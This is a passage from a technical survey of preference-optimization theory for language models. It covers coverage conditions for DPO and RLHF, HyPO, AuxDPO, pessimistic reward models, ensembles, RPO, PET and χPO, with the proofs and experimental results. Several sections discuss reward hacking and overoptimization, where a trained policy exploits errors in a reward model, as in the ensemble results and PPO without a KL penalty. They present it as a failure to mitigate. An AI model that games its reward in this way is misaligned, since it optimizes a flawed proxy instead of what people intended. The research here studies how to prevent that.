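Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is both necessary and sufficient for DPO. To prove necessity, they show that whenever global coverage fails, some policy fits the rewards on the data to within ε and still has a value of minus infinity. They prove a similar result for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Accuracy on the data alone therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, but these are worst-case results, and DPO could still do well on a particular dataset.

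Global coverage with constant C is sufficient because it bounds the suboptimality of any DPO policy that meets the accuracy condition by a constant times C√ε.

RLHF with a reward model needs less, provided that every score lies between −R′ and R′. The reference policy pays no KL cost, so its value under the reward model is at least −R′. The trained policy maximises that value, so it does at least as well, and its average score is at most R′. It follows that

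R′ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ −R′, so KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

Only policies within this KL ball matter. The suboptimality is at most a constant times √ε multiplied by the largest ratio π/π_ref inside the ball, which never exceeds C. Single-policy coverage is enough for methods with explicit pessimism, but Song and colleagues conjecture that it is not enough for this kind of RLHF, because a small KL divergence still allows very large ratios.

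### Very poor coverage instead of none

A language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so the ratio π/π_ref is always finite. Global coverage therefore formally holds, and the infinite loss disappears, but the constant C is enormous. If y₃ has a reference probability of one in a billion, C is 10⁹, and with ε = 0.01 the theorem limits the suboptimality to about 10⁸ times a constant, which is too loose to be useful to a developer.

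Nearly the same policy also remains a counterexample. The error on y₃ now counts towards ε, but with a weight of 10⁻⁹. Suppose all three responses have a reward of 0. A policy that produces y₃ 63% of the time has an implicit reward of about 2 for it, which adds only 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the mean squared error.

In this case the reference policy is optimal, so the suboptimality equals the KL penalty, which is 1.2. If y₃ is instead a 100-token response with a reference probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹, the suboptimality is 4.3. The suboptimality therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/π_ref(y₃), while the bound grows with 1/π_ref(y₃) itself. Although the suboptimality is finite, the policy still puts most of its probability on a response that the reference model would almost never generate.

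Song and colleagues give a related example in an appendix. One response has a reference probability of 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward is too high by n for that response and exact for all others. The mean squared error is then 1/n², which approaches zero as n grows. With n = 10, the response has a probability of one in 10,000, its reward is too high by 10, and the mean squared error is 0.01. If all responses have the same true reward and β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives this response practically every time.

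### How much the bound on rewards contributes

A bounded reward model would prevent an overestimate of 10, so the bound may explain RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could output unlimited scores. They consider that unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward, however, is a log-ratio of probabilities and has no natural limit.

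They also prove that DPO has the same guarantee as RLHF if one adds the constraint KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β. The theorem therefore does not require a separate reward model. DPO lacks control over the policy's behaviour outside the data, and bounding the rewards is one way to provide it.

The bound constrains the policy much less when β is small. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that π/π_ref is at most e^(2/β), which is 7.4 for β = 1 and 490 million for β = 0.1.

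Suppose the reward model scores the earlier response, which has a reference probability of one in 10,000, at 1 and every other response at −1. With β = 1, the RLHF policy produces that response 0.07% of the time. A DPO policy with β = 1 could produce an uncovered response 9.5% of the time at ε = 0.01, so the bound helps a great deal here. But with β = 0.1, the RLHF policy produces the rare response more than 99.99% of the time. If the true reward of every response were −1, the reward model's mean squared error would be only 0.0004.

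A KL ball of radius 20 contains the policy that always gives the rare response, whose ratio is 10,000. The theorem therefore remains true in this case, but its guarantee is no better than DPO's. The separation between the two methods is meaningful when β is comparable to the range of the rewards, but developers often set β much lower.

### Where training puts the leftover probability

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that Song and colleagues show only that a bad policy exists, leaving it unclear whether DPO would ever output that policy.

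A lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn any policy that minimises the DPO loss into other minimisers. Multiplying the policy's probabilities for all the responses in the data by the same factor below one, and distributing the leftover probability among the other responses in any way, gives a policy that still minimises the loss. The counterexample policy is therefore an exact minimiser of the DPO loss, and so is a policy that gives y₃ 99% of the time.

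Training may be unable to reach some minimisers of the DPO loss. In the simplest case, the policy is a table with one adjustable logit (an unnormalised log-probability) for each response. For each comparison, gradient descent raises the winner's logit, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A very rare response that is missing from the data can gain probability only through normalisation, and not by much. For example, if the reference policy gives two compared responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, training can multiply the probability of a rare third response by at most 1.67. In this setting, DPO would never move y₃ from one in a billion to 63%.

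Kim and colleagues prove that a response missing from the data gets no direct gradient, as do Pan, Cai and colleagues in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). DPO therefore doesn't directly promote a response that nobody compared, whether it is good or bad.

Pan and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat prompts with several responses each. They scored the responses with a reward model and varied the quality of the winners and losers separately. They then measured the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses a model as judge. With the worst responses as losers, improving the winners from low quality to the best available raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the losers while keeping the best responses as winners had a smaller effect, with win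 rates between 33.6% and 36.5%.

The proofs assume that each response can be adjusted separately, but in a language model all responses share the same weights. Kim and colleagues examined the difference by taking one gradient step on a single comparison. The winner's probability rose, the loser's fell and unrelated responses hardly changed, as the theory predicts. But a response similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many winners lost probability. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and the losers often lose probability too. The lost probability has to go to other responses, as it does in the counterexample.

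Whether this displacement does harm depends on how the model generalises. Song and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 responses, 16 features and a linear reward. All 10,000 comparisons used only the first 50 responses, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised that of the best response. Displacement helped here because the features allowed both methods to extrapolate correctly.

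They then removed the features and used 500 unrelated responses, half of which appeared in the comparisons. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although their rewards were random numbers between −10 and 10. The training details must matter here, because plain gradient descent on separate logits, starting from a uniform reference policy, would lower that average. DPO's loss therefore permits the behaviour in the counterexample, and the architecture and optimiser determine its extent.

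### HyPO: a KL penalty on fresh samples

Measuring KL(π ‖ π_ref) takes samples from the current policy, which DPO never draws. Song and colleagues' algorithm, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds this measurement to DPO. It minimises

DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons. It also samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy and computes log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for each. The KL term's update lowers the probability of the response with the higher log-ratio and raises that of the other. Nobody labels these responses and no reward model scores them, so HyPO is online but needs no new preference data.

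In the three-response problem, a policy that gave y₃ 63% of the time would sample it almost immediately. The log-ratio for y₃ would be very large, so the KL term would lower its probability.

The guarantee above applies to DPO with a hard limit of 2R′/β on the KL divergence. Since nobody knows the right R′, HyPO instead uses a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. Song and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for summarisation. They trained two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, on about 93,000 TL;DR comparisons. GPT-4 then judged 600 summaries from each model.

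| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three training runs. The improvement in win rate is clearer for the larger model, where the standard deviations were 0.4 points for DPO and 1.9 for HyPO. For the smaller model, both standard deviations were about 2.5 points, so a gap of 4 points is less convincing. The reduction in KL divergence is much larger than the variation between runs for both models. HyPO also kept the KL divergence lower when Song and colleagues extended training to five passes through the data.

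Even so, a KL divergence of 49 implies an average ratio π/π_ref of at least e⁴⁹, or about 2 × 10²¹. HyPO reduces the drift from the reference policy but still leaves the policy far from the region where the coverage bounds are useful.

The chat results are more mixed. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open chat model, on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO reduced the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. All three models averaged between 65.1 and 65.5 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. HyPO's chat run also penalized response length, which DPO's did not, so the KL term may not explain all of HyPO's advantage.

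HyPO keeps DPO's memory advantage because it needs neither a reward model nor a critic, but it is much slower. On chat, one pass through the data took 3 hours with DPO and 18 hours with HyPO on the same eight GPUs. On TL;DR, DPO took 1 to 2 hours and HyPO took 4 to 5.

HyPO's win rates on TL;DR also remained below those earlier work reported for PPO in a similar set-up. Since HyPO adds control over KL, the lack of that control is probably not DPO's only weakness. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model may also generalise better than DPO's implicit reward.

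### When the policy cannot express the true reward

DPO's derivation allows π to be any policy, but a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Its implicit rewards can therefore represent only a small part of all possible reward functions, and the model is misspecified if the true reward is not among them. Gopalan and colleagues show that global coverage is then not sufficient for DPO, even with unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons.

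In their example, the responses a₁, a₂ and a₃ have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/3, so the largest possible ratio π/π_ref is only 3. The policy has a single parameter θ, which raises the logit of a₁ by θ and lowers that of a₂ by the same amount. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between a₁ and a₃. Since a₁ is better than a₃, DPO increases θ to fit these comparisons, but this also lowers the probability of a₂, the best response.

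With β = 1, the numbers work out as follows.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | DPO, mostly a₁ against a₃ | DPO, all pairs equally often | Best policy available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 33% | 67% | 21% | 9% |
| a₂ | 3 | 33% | 9% | 48% | 67% |
| a₃ | 1 | 33% | 24% | 31% | 24% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.17 | 2.42 |

With mostly a₁–a₃ comparisons, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. This dataset hardly contains a₂, so its coverage is poor even though the reference policy's is excellent. If both responses in each pair were drawn from the reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common. DPO would then improve the policy instead of making it worse, but the result would still fall well short of the best available policy, which RLHF would find if it had the right reward model. Gopalan and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds even without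 the unbalanced data.

This is consistent with Song and colleagues' sufficiency theorem, which assumes that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the data. In this example, no value of θ makes it accurate.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the preferences that the policy cannot express, and a penalty confines them to changes that would not affect the RLHF solution. Llama-3.1-8B trained with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. When trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the model scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. These are large gains, but the experiments don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores.

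Reward models can also be misspecified. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimal policy? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
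| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either method can win |

If neither model is adequate but the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as DPO's implicit reward, the two methods perform equally well. In that case, a version of DPO that collects new labels during training can outperform both.

Shi and colleagues argue that the second row is more common in practice than the third, because a policy has to learn a harder function than a reward model does. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy generates one token at a time, so its probability for the first token has to reflect the rewards of every possible continuation, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to generate each one.

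They illustrate this with a task in which the policy writes two tokens. The first token has d features, and only k of them affect the reward. A reward model can use this sparsity, so it needs on the order of k log d comparisons. DPO needs on the order of d because it learns the optimal policy's weights. For the first token, these weights mix the reward with the reference policy's probabilities for the second token, so they may depend on all d features. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the reward model needs about 90 comparisons and DPO about 10,000, ignoring constants.

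The proof is less decisive for large datasets. With n comparisons, an easily computed estimator of the reward model has error at most of order √(k log d/n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For the same d and k, the first bound is smaller only up to about a million comparisons. A second estimator achieves k log d/n, which is smaller than d/n at every sample size, but it requires a computationally demanding search over sets of features.

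Shi and colleagues also trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset. The separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. This result supports their explanation and Song and colleagues' guess about why HyPO fell short of PPO, though only for a small, old model.

### Tests of offline and online training

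Comparisons between offline and online methods often change several things at once, such as the source of the responses, the source of the labels and the loss. HyPO is a relatively clean test on TL;DR because it adds only unlabelled samples to DPO, which raised the win rate by 4 to 6 points.

Pan and colleagues ran two further tests with unlabelled samples. In one, they replaced part of a fixed dataset with pairs whose losing responses came from the model being trained. Replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the winning responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% brought no further gain. With good winning responses and 10% replacement, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

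In the other test, they kept the best available responses as permanent winners and sampled new losers from the current policy throughout training. They prove that for small β this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners with a KL penalty, and the two methods scored similarly in the experiment. On UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and continued fine-tuning reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset of conversations, they reached 19.0% and 18.7%. Sampling from the current policy therefore adds little if none of the sampled responses can become winners.

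*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025) is the broadest of these comparisons. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues tuned seventeen algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, in more than 3,500 training runs, and measured how often each trained model beat its starting point. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The other dataset contains conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

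| Algorithm | TL;DR | Helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online version) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE with baseline is a simpler algorithm related to PPO that compares each reward with an expected value and omits PPO's clipping. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 3 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is right only 70% of the time. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but PPO trails by about 10 points.

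Spangher and colleagues' version of DPO collects new comparisons during training instead of relying on a fixed dataset, so their result doesn't show how offline DPO compares with PPO. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Song and colleagues, who placed PPO above DPO on the same summarisation task. It does show that sampling from the current policy doesn't guarantee better performance, since PPO does that too and did much worse.

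## Optimising against the worst plausible reward model

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator avoids the four-response failure, but only when rewards are linear in fixed features. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to any class of reward models, including neural networks, with almost the same guarantee. However, a policy's worst case has a simple formula only for linear rewards, so later algorithms have had to approximate it for neural networks.

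### Keeping every reward model that fits

The algorithm has three steps. It first fits a reward model r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, as usual. It then keeps every reward model in the class whose total log-likelihood is within a fixed slack ζ of r̂'s. Finally, it chooses the policy

π̂ = argmax over π of min over plausible r of ( E_π[r] − E_μ[r] ),

where μ is a baseline distribution of responses. The baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

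In the earlier example, A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Suppose A won 731 of 1,000 comparisons with B and lost its only comparison with C. No two rewards may differ by more than 5, and ζ is 3. Maximum likelihood puts C about 4 above A. But a reward model that puts C 3 below A has a log-likelihood only 3 lower, so it stays in the set of plausible reward models. Every model in that set puts A between 0.8 and 1.2 above B, because A and B were compared 1,000 times. If the baseline is an even mix of A and B, the worst-case scores are 0.4 for A, −0.6 for B and about −2.5 for C, so the algorithm chooses A.

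The baseline also provides a safety guarantee. The baseline scores zero under every reward model, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the set contains the true reward, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend using the responses in the dataset as the baseline.

The main theorem compares the learned policy with any target policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

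C(π) · κ · √(log(N/δ)/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and N measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, log N is roughly the number of features.

C(π) measures coverage as the largest value of a ratio across the reward models in the class. The numerator is a model's average error in the predicted reward difference between the target's responses and the baseline's, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. C(π) is at most the square root of the largest density ratio between the target and the data, and it can be much smaller if the reward models generalise well. This is a single-policy guarantee because it depends only on the target's coverage.

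The factor κ arises because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the difference in reward is large. When one response is much better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so the labels give little information about the exact size of the difference. κ is 9.5 if rewards range over an interval of length 2, and about 22,000 if the length is 10. The required number of comparisons grows with κ², so the wider range needs about 5 million times as many.

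### Why covering each token is not enough

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees a reward at every step, and data that covers each step separately is often enough. Zhan and colleagues prove that this is not enough when people compare whole responses.

The construction amounts to a response of two tokens, each either a or b. The dataset contains only "ab" and "ba", equally often. One possible reward function gives a point for every a, and another gives a point for every b. Both give "ab" and "ba" a reward of 1, so each response wins half the time under either function, and no number of comparisons between them can tell the two functions apart. The best response is "aa" under the first function and "bb" under the second, with a reward of 2. But any response's rewards under the two functions add up to 2, so every policy earns an average of at most 1 under one of them, which is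 at least 1 less than the best response earns.

Each token is well covered, since a and b both appear half the time in each position, but the dataset never contains "aa" or "bb". Zhan and colleagues also prove a second lower bound in which the error grows with the square root of the whole-response ratio, so their guarantee's dependence on that ratio is unavoidable in general. In the example they use to prove it, a response that makes up 1/C of the data is either slightly better or slightly worse than the alternative. If C is 1,000 and the difference is 0.1, finding out which takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons, because only about 200 of them include both responses.

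This is a problem for long responses because the per-token ratios multiply. If every token is 1.1 times as likely under the policy as in the data, the ratio for a 100-token response is about 14,000.

Asking people to compare individual steps would help. Zhan and colleagues show that step-level coverage is then sufficient, provided the best action at each step is usually better than the others by a clear margin. But their model assumes that the labeller judges each step by how well things would turn out if every later step were optimal, which is hard to do from half a sentence.

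### The cost of the inner minimum

With neural networks, searching for a policy's worst case becomes a non-convex training problem, as does computing Zhu and colleagues' estimator. If gradient descent misses the true minimum, the policy's score will be too high.

The search must also start again whenever the policy changes. Solving the inner problem afresh for each of 1,000 policy updates means training 1,000 reward models. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general.

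They suggest replacing the hard limit on how badly the reward model can fit the comparisons with a penalty. The reward model then minimises the policy's score plus a multiple of its own loss on the comparisons, and training alternates between a gradient step for the policy and one for the reward model. Each step takes little compute, but they don't prove that the alternation converges.

### Ensembles of reward models

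A simpler approach is to train several reward models, say five, on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and use the lowest of their scores. The minimum is then taken over those five models instead of every plausible one.

Five reward models need five times as much computation as one, both to train and to score each sampled response. If each model has 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, the weights occupy 70 gigabytes instead of 14.

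The benefit depends on how much the members disagree. If their errors on an unseen response are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.5 below. But members trained on the same data can share an error. In the example above, maximum likelihood leads every member to score C about 4 above A, so the minimum is as wrong as any single score. If each member were trained on a random resample of the data, about a third of them would be trained without the misleading comparison, but those members would have no data on C.

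The published results are consistent with this argument. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) state their finding in their title, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### RPO: exchanging the minimum and the maximum

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, get rid of the inner search altogether. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), starts from a penalised version of the worst-case problem:

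max over π of min over r of η( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r).

Here L(r) is the reward model's usual loss on the comparisons, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. A reward model that fits badly has a large L(r), so the minimisation avoids it without a sharp boundary between plausible and implausible models.

If the class contains the true reward and all rewards lie between 0 and R, the solution has a single-policy guarantee with a bound that shrinks like 1/√n, but the constants are large. Even with a coverage coefficient of 1, no KL cost and the smallest possible reward class, the bound at 95% confidence doesn't fall below 1 until n reaches about 860 for R = 1 and about 2 billion for R = 5.

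Liu and colleagues then exchange the minimum and the maximum, so that the problem selects one reward model first and the best policy for it second. For a fixed reward, the best policy is π_r, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), and its KL-penalised value is β log Z. The problem becomes

min over r of η( β log Z − E_base[r] ) + L(r).

The DPO substitution, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, cancels the β log Z terms. What remains, apart from a constant, is

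DPO loss + ηβ · E_base[ −log π(y|x) ].

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the winning responses as the baseline, so the developer only has to add their negative log-probability to the DPO loss. RPO takes no extra computation because DPO already computes these log-probabilities.

The added term resolves Song and colleagues' three-response counterexample, in which the DPO loss is the same for the optimal policy and for one that gives y₃ 63% of the time. The supervised loss is exactly 1 higher for the second policy, so adding it with any positive weight makes the total loss lower for the optimal policy.

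When a comparison is misleading, C is the winning response and RPO imitates it, so the effect is less obvious. As an example, we use the 1,001 comparisons above, a reference policy that gives C 0.1% of the time and splits the rest between A and B, β = 0.1 and η = 0.005. The DPO loss alone keeps falling as C's probability approaches 100%, while the exact minimum of the RPO loss gives C about 8% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons of A with B instead of 1,000, C's share falls to about 1%. The supervised term works here because C makes up a small fraction of the winners.

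### How RPO performs

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. One started from Mistral-7B and used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other started from Gemma-7B and used a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. GPT-4 was the judge.

| Starting model | Measure | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% |
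| Gemma-7B | MT-Bench score | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In direct comparisons on held-out prompts, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly different from 50%. A variant that averages the supervised loss over each response's tokens raised Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 45.3% to 49.9% but made no difference on the standard version of a Python programming test.

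RPO also kept the log-probability of winning responses notably higher than DPO did during training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of less overoptimisation, but it is weak evidence because RPO's added term directly rewards a higher log-probability for those responses.

RPO did worse than DPO in a later test by other researchers. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR with both methods. RPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 34.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO's. RPO was also slightly behind on IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review positively, scoring 93.5 against DPO's 95.0.

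### The step that needs convexity

The guarantee for the original problem, which has the maximum over policies outside the minimum over reward models, holds for reward classes of any shape. The RPO loss comes from the problem with the maximum and minimum exchanged, and the two problems have the same solution only under an extra condition. Liu and colleagues justify the exchange with Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem.

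That theorem requires the objective to be "convex-like" in the reward model. For any two reward models in the class and any weighting of them, the class must contain a third model whose objective value is no higher than the weighted average of the first two models' values, and the same third model must work for every policy. The condition holds if the class contains every weighted average of its members. The class of linear rewards does, but the class of neural networks of a fixed size does not, because averaging the scores of two networks generally gives a function that no network of that size can produce.

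Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the guarantee can fail without this condition. Their counterexample has two prompts, four responses and just two possible reward functions. These are the rewards for one of the prompts:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward function r₁ | Reward function r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
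| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

Suppose r₁ is the true reward. For large n, about 37% of datasets contain neither a₁ nor a₂ with this prompt, and r₁ and r₂ fit those datasets equally well. The policy "always a₀" earns 0.5 under both rewards, and the data covers it well, with a ratio of 2. Solving the original worst-case problem would give this policy or one about as good.

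In the exchanged problem, one reward function must be chosen before the policy, and nothing in the data favours r₁. If r₂ is chosen, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the resulting policy gives a₂ 69% of the time. Since a₂ is worthless, the average reward on this prompt falls to 0.16. Adding the average of r₁ and r₂ to the class would prevent this. That function gives a₀, a₁ and a₂ a reward of 0.5 each, so it would attain the minimum and the policy would almost always give a₀.

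A larger β also helps on this prompt, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference. But on the other prompt, a₀ is better than the other responses by a small margin, and a large β prevents the policy from choosing it consistently. Huang and colleagues prove that if β is below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.054 for n = 10,000 comparisons, the loss has a constant probability of staying above a fixed amount however large n is. Above that threshold, the loss can shrink no faster than 1/log n. At that rate, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would halve the loss, whereas a 1/√n rate would divide it by 100.

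This shows that the RPO loss has no single-policy guarantee for general reward classes. It is harder to judge how much that matters for language models. A class of two functions is about as far from convex as possible, while a large network might approximate the average of two others quite well. But nobody has shown that real networks approximate such averages closely enough for the guarantee to apply. Huang and colleagues designed their own algorithm, χPO, to work without the convexity condition.

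### PET: making one reward model pessimistic

Xu and colleagues keep a separate reward model. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to be pessimistic, then trains a policy on it. They leave out the KL penalty used in RPO, arguing that it adds unnecessary caution because the worst-case objective is already pessimistic.

Without the penalty, the best policy for a reward model no longer has a convenient formula. PET gets round this by considering only best-of-k policies, which draw k responses from a fixed base model and return the one with the highest score. Choosing by r gives the highest average r of any way of choosing among the same k responses. The inner maximum is therefore solved automatically, and the problem reduces to

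min over r of E_best-of-k[r] − E_ref[r] + w · L(r),

where w is the weight on fitting the comparisons.

At each step, the base model generates k responses to each prompt, and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. A gradient update then lowers that response's score relative to the score of a response from the reference policy. The loss on the comparisons keeps the reward model from lowering scores that the data supports. PET trains only the reward model, since the base model stays fixed, but it needs many samples, and Xu and colleagues mostly use k = 64.

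If the reward model overrates C and the base model gives C 0.1% of the time, C appears in about 6% of groups of 64, and PET will often push C's score down. If C's probability is one in a million, it appears in about one group in 16,000, so PET would rarely correct the error directly, although lowering the scores of similar responses might correct it indirectly.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee like that of Liu and colleagues, but without the KL term. The guarantee compares PET's best-of-k policy with any other best-of-k policy that the data covers. PET also selects a reward model before selecting a policy, and the theorem's stated assumptions don't include convexity, so the objection by Huang and colleagues appears to apply here too. The damage would be limited for small k, because a best-of-64 policy can make a response at most 64 times as likely as the base model does.

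The experiments used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for both the policy and the reward model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the summaries with human-written ones from TL;DR. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate was 32.0% with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. PET also did better with 16, 32 and 128 samples, by 3 to 10 percentage points.

The most striking results come from PPO, with and without a KL penalty.

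| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty ruins the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but improves the one trained on the pessimistic model. PET therefore seems to remove the errors that PPO would otherwise exploit. However, the best result with PET is only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so on this task the extra training mostly replaces the penalty. DPO scored 38.8% in the same comparison, and χPO scored 39.2%. When the judge compared the summaries directly, PPO with PET won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time against the other methods. Its lead was clearer on IMDB, where it scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for ordinary PPO. The model used for the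 IMDB evaluation had also generated the preference labels.

The theorem covers only best-of-k policies, so it doesn't explain why PPO works so well with the pessimistic reward model. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from its base model. The PPO policy's divergence from the reference was 114, which implies an average density ratio of at least 10⁴⁹.

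## χPO: a stronger penalty for leaving the data

RPO avoids the search for a worst-case reward model, but its guarantee requires a convex class of reward models. Huang and colleagues instead change the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Their algorithm, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO and takes about as much computation. Its single-policy guarantee does not require convexity.

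### What a rare response costs

Suppose the reference policy gives a response with probability one in a billion, and training raises that to one half while scaling down all the others in proportion. The log-ratio is about 20 for this response and −0.7 for the rest, so the KL divergence is 9.7. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.48 reward units. If the reward model overrates the response by 1, the change adds 0.5 to the estimated reward, more than the penalty.

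The average of π/π_ref over the new policy's own responses, C, is 2.5 × 10⁸. C limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses is ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error over the new policy's responses is at most ε√C. A reward model that overrates the rare response by 1 and is right everywhere else has ε = 0.00003. Since √C is about 16,000, the bound is 0.5, which is exactly how much the model overrates the new policy.

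The χ² divergence measures this directly:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = ½(C − 1).

With β = 0.05, a χ² penalty for the same change would be about 6 million reward units. The next table uses the earlier reference policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001.

| Policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Always B | 2.30 | 4.5 |
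| Always C | 9.21 | 5,000 |
| C with probability 1%, otherwise like the reference | 0.036 | 0.49 |

Under χ², unlike KL, the last policy is further from the reference than "always A".

The two divergences are nearly equal for small changes. Raising a response's probability from 10% to 12% gives a divergence of 0.0021 under KL and 0.0022 under χ². *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also notes that the difference is small when policies cannot move far from the reference. It proves a single-policy guarantee for a χ² method that uses both ratings and comparisons of responses.

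### From the penalty to a loss

χPO starts from an objective with both penalties:

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

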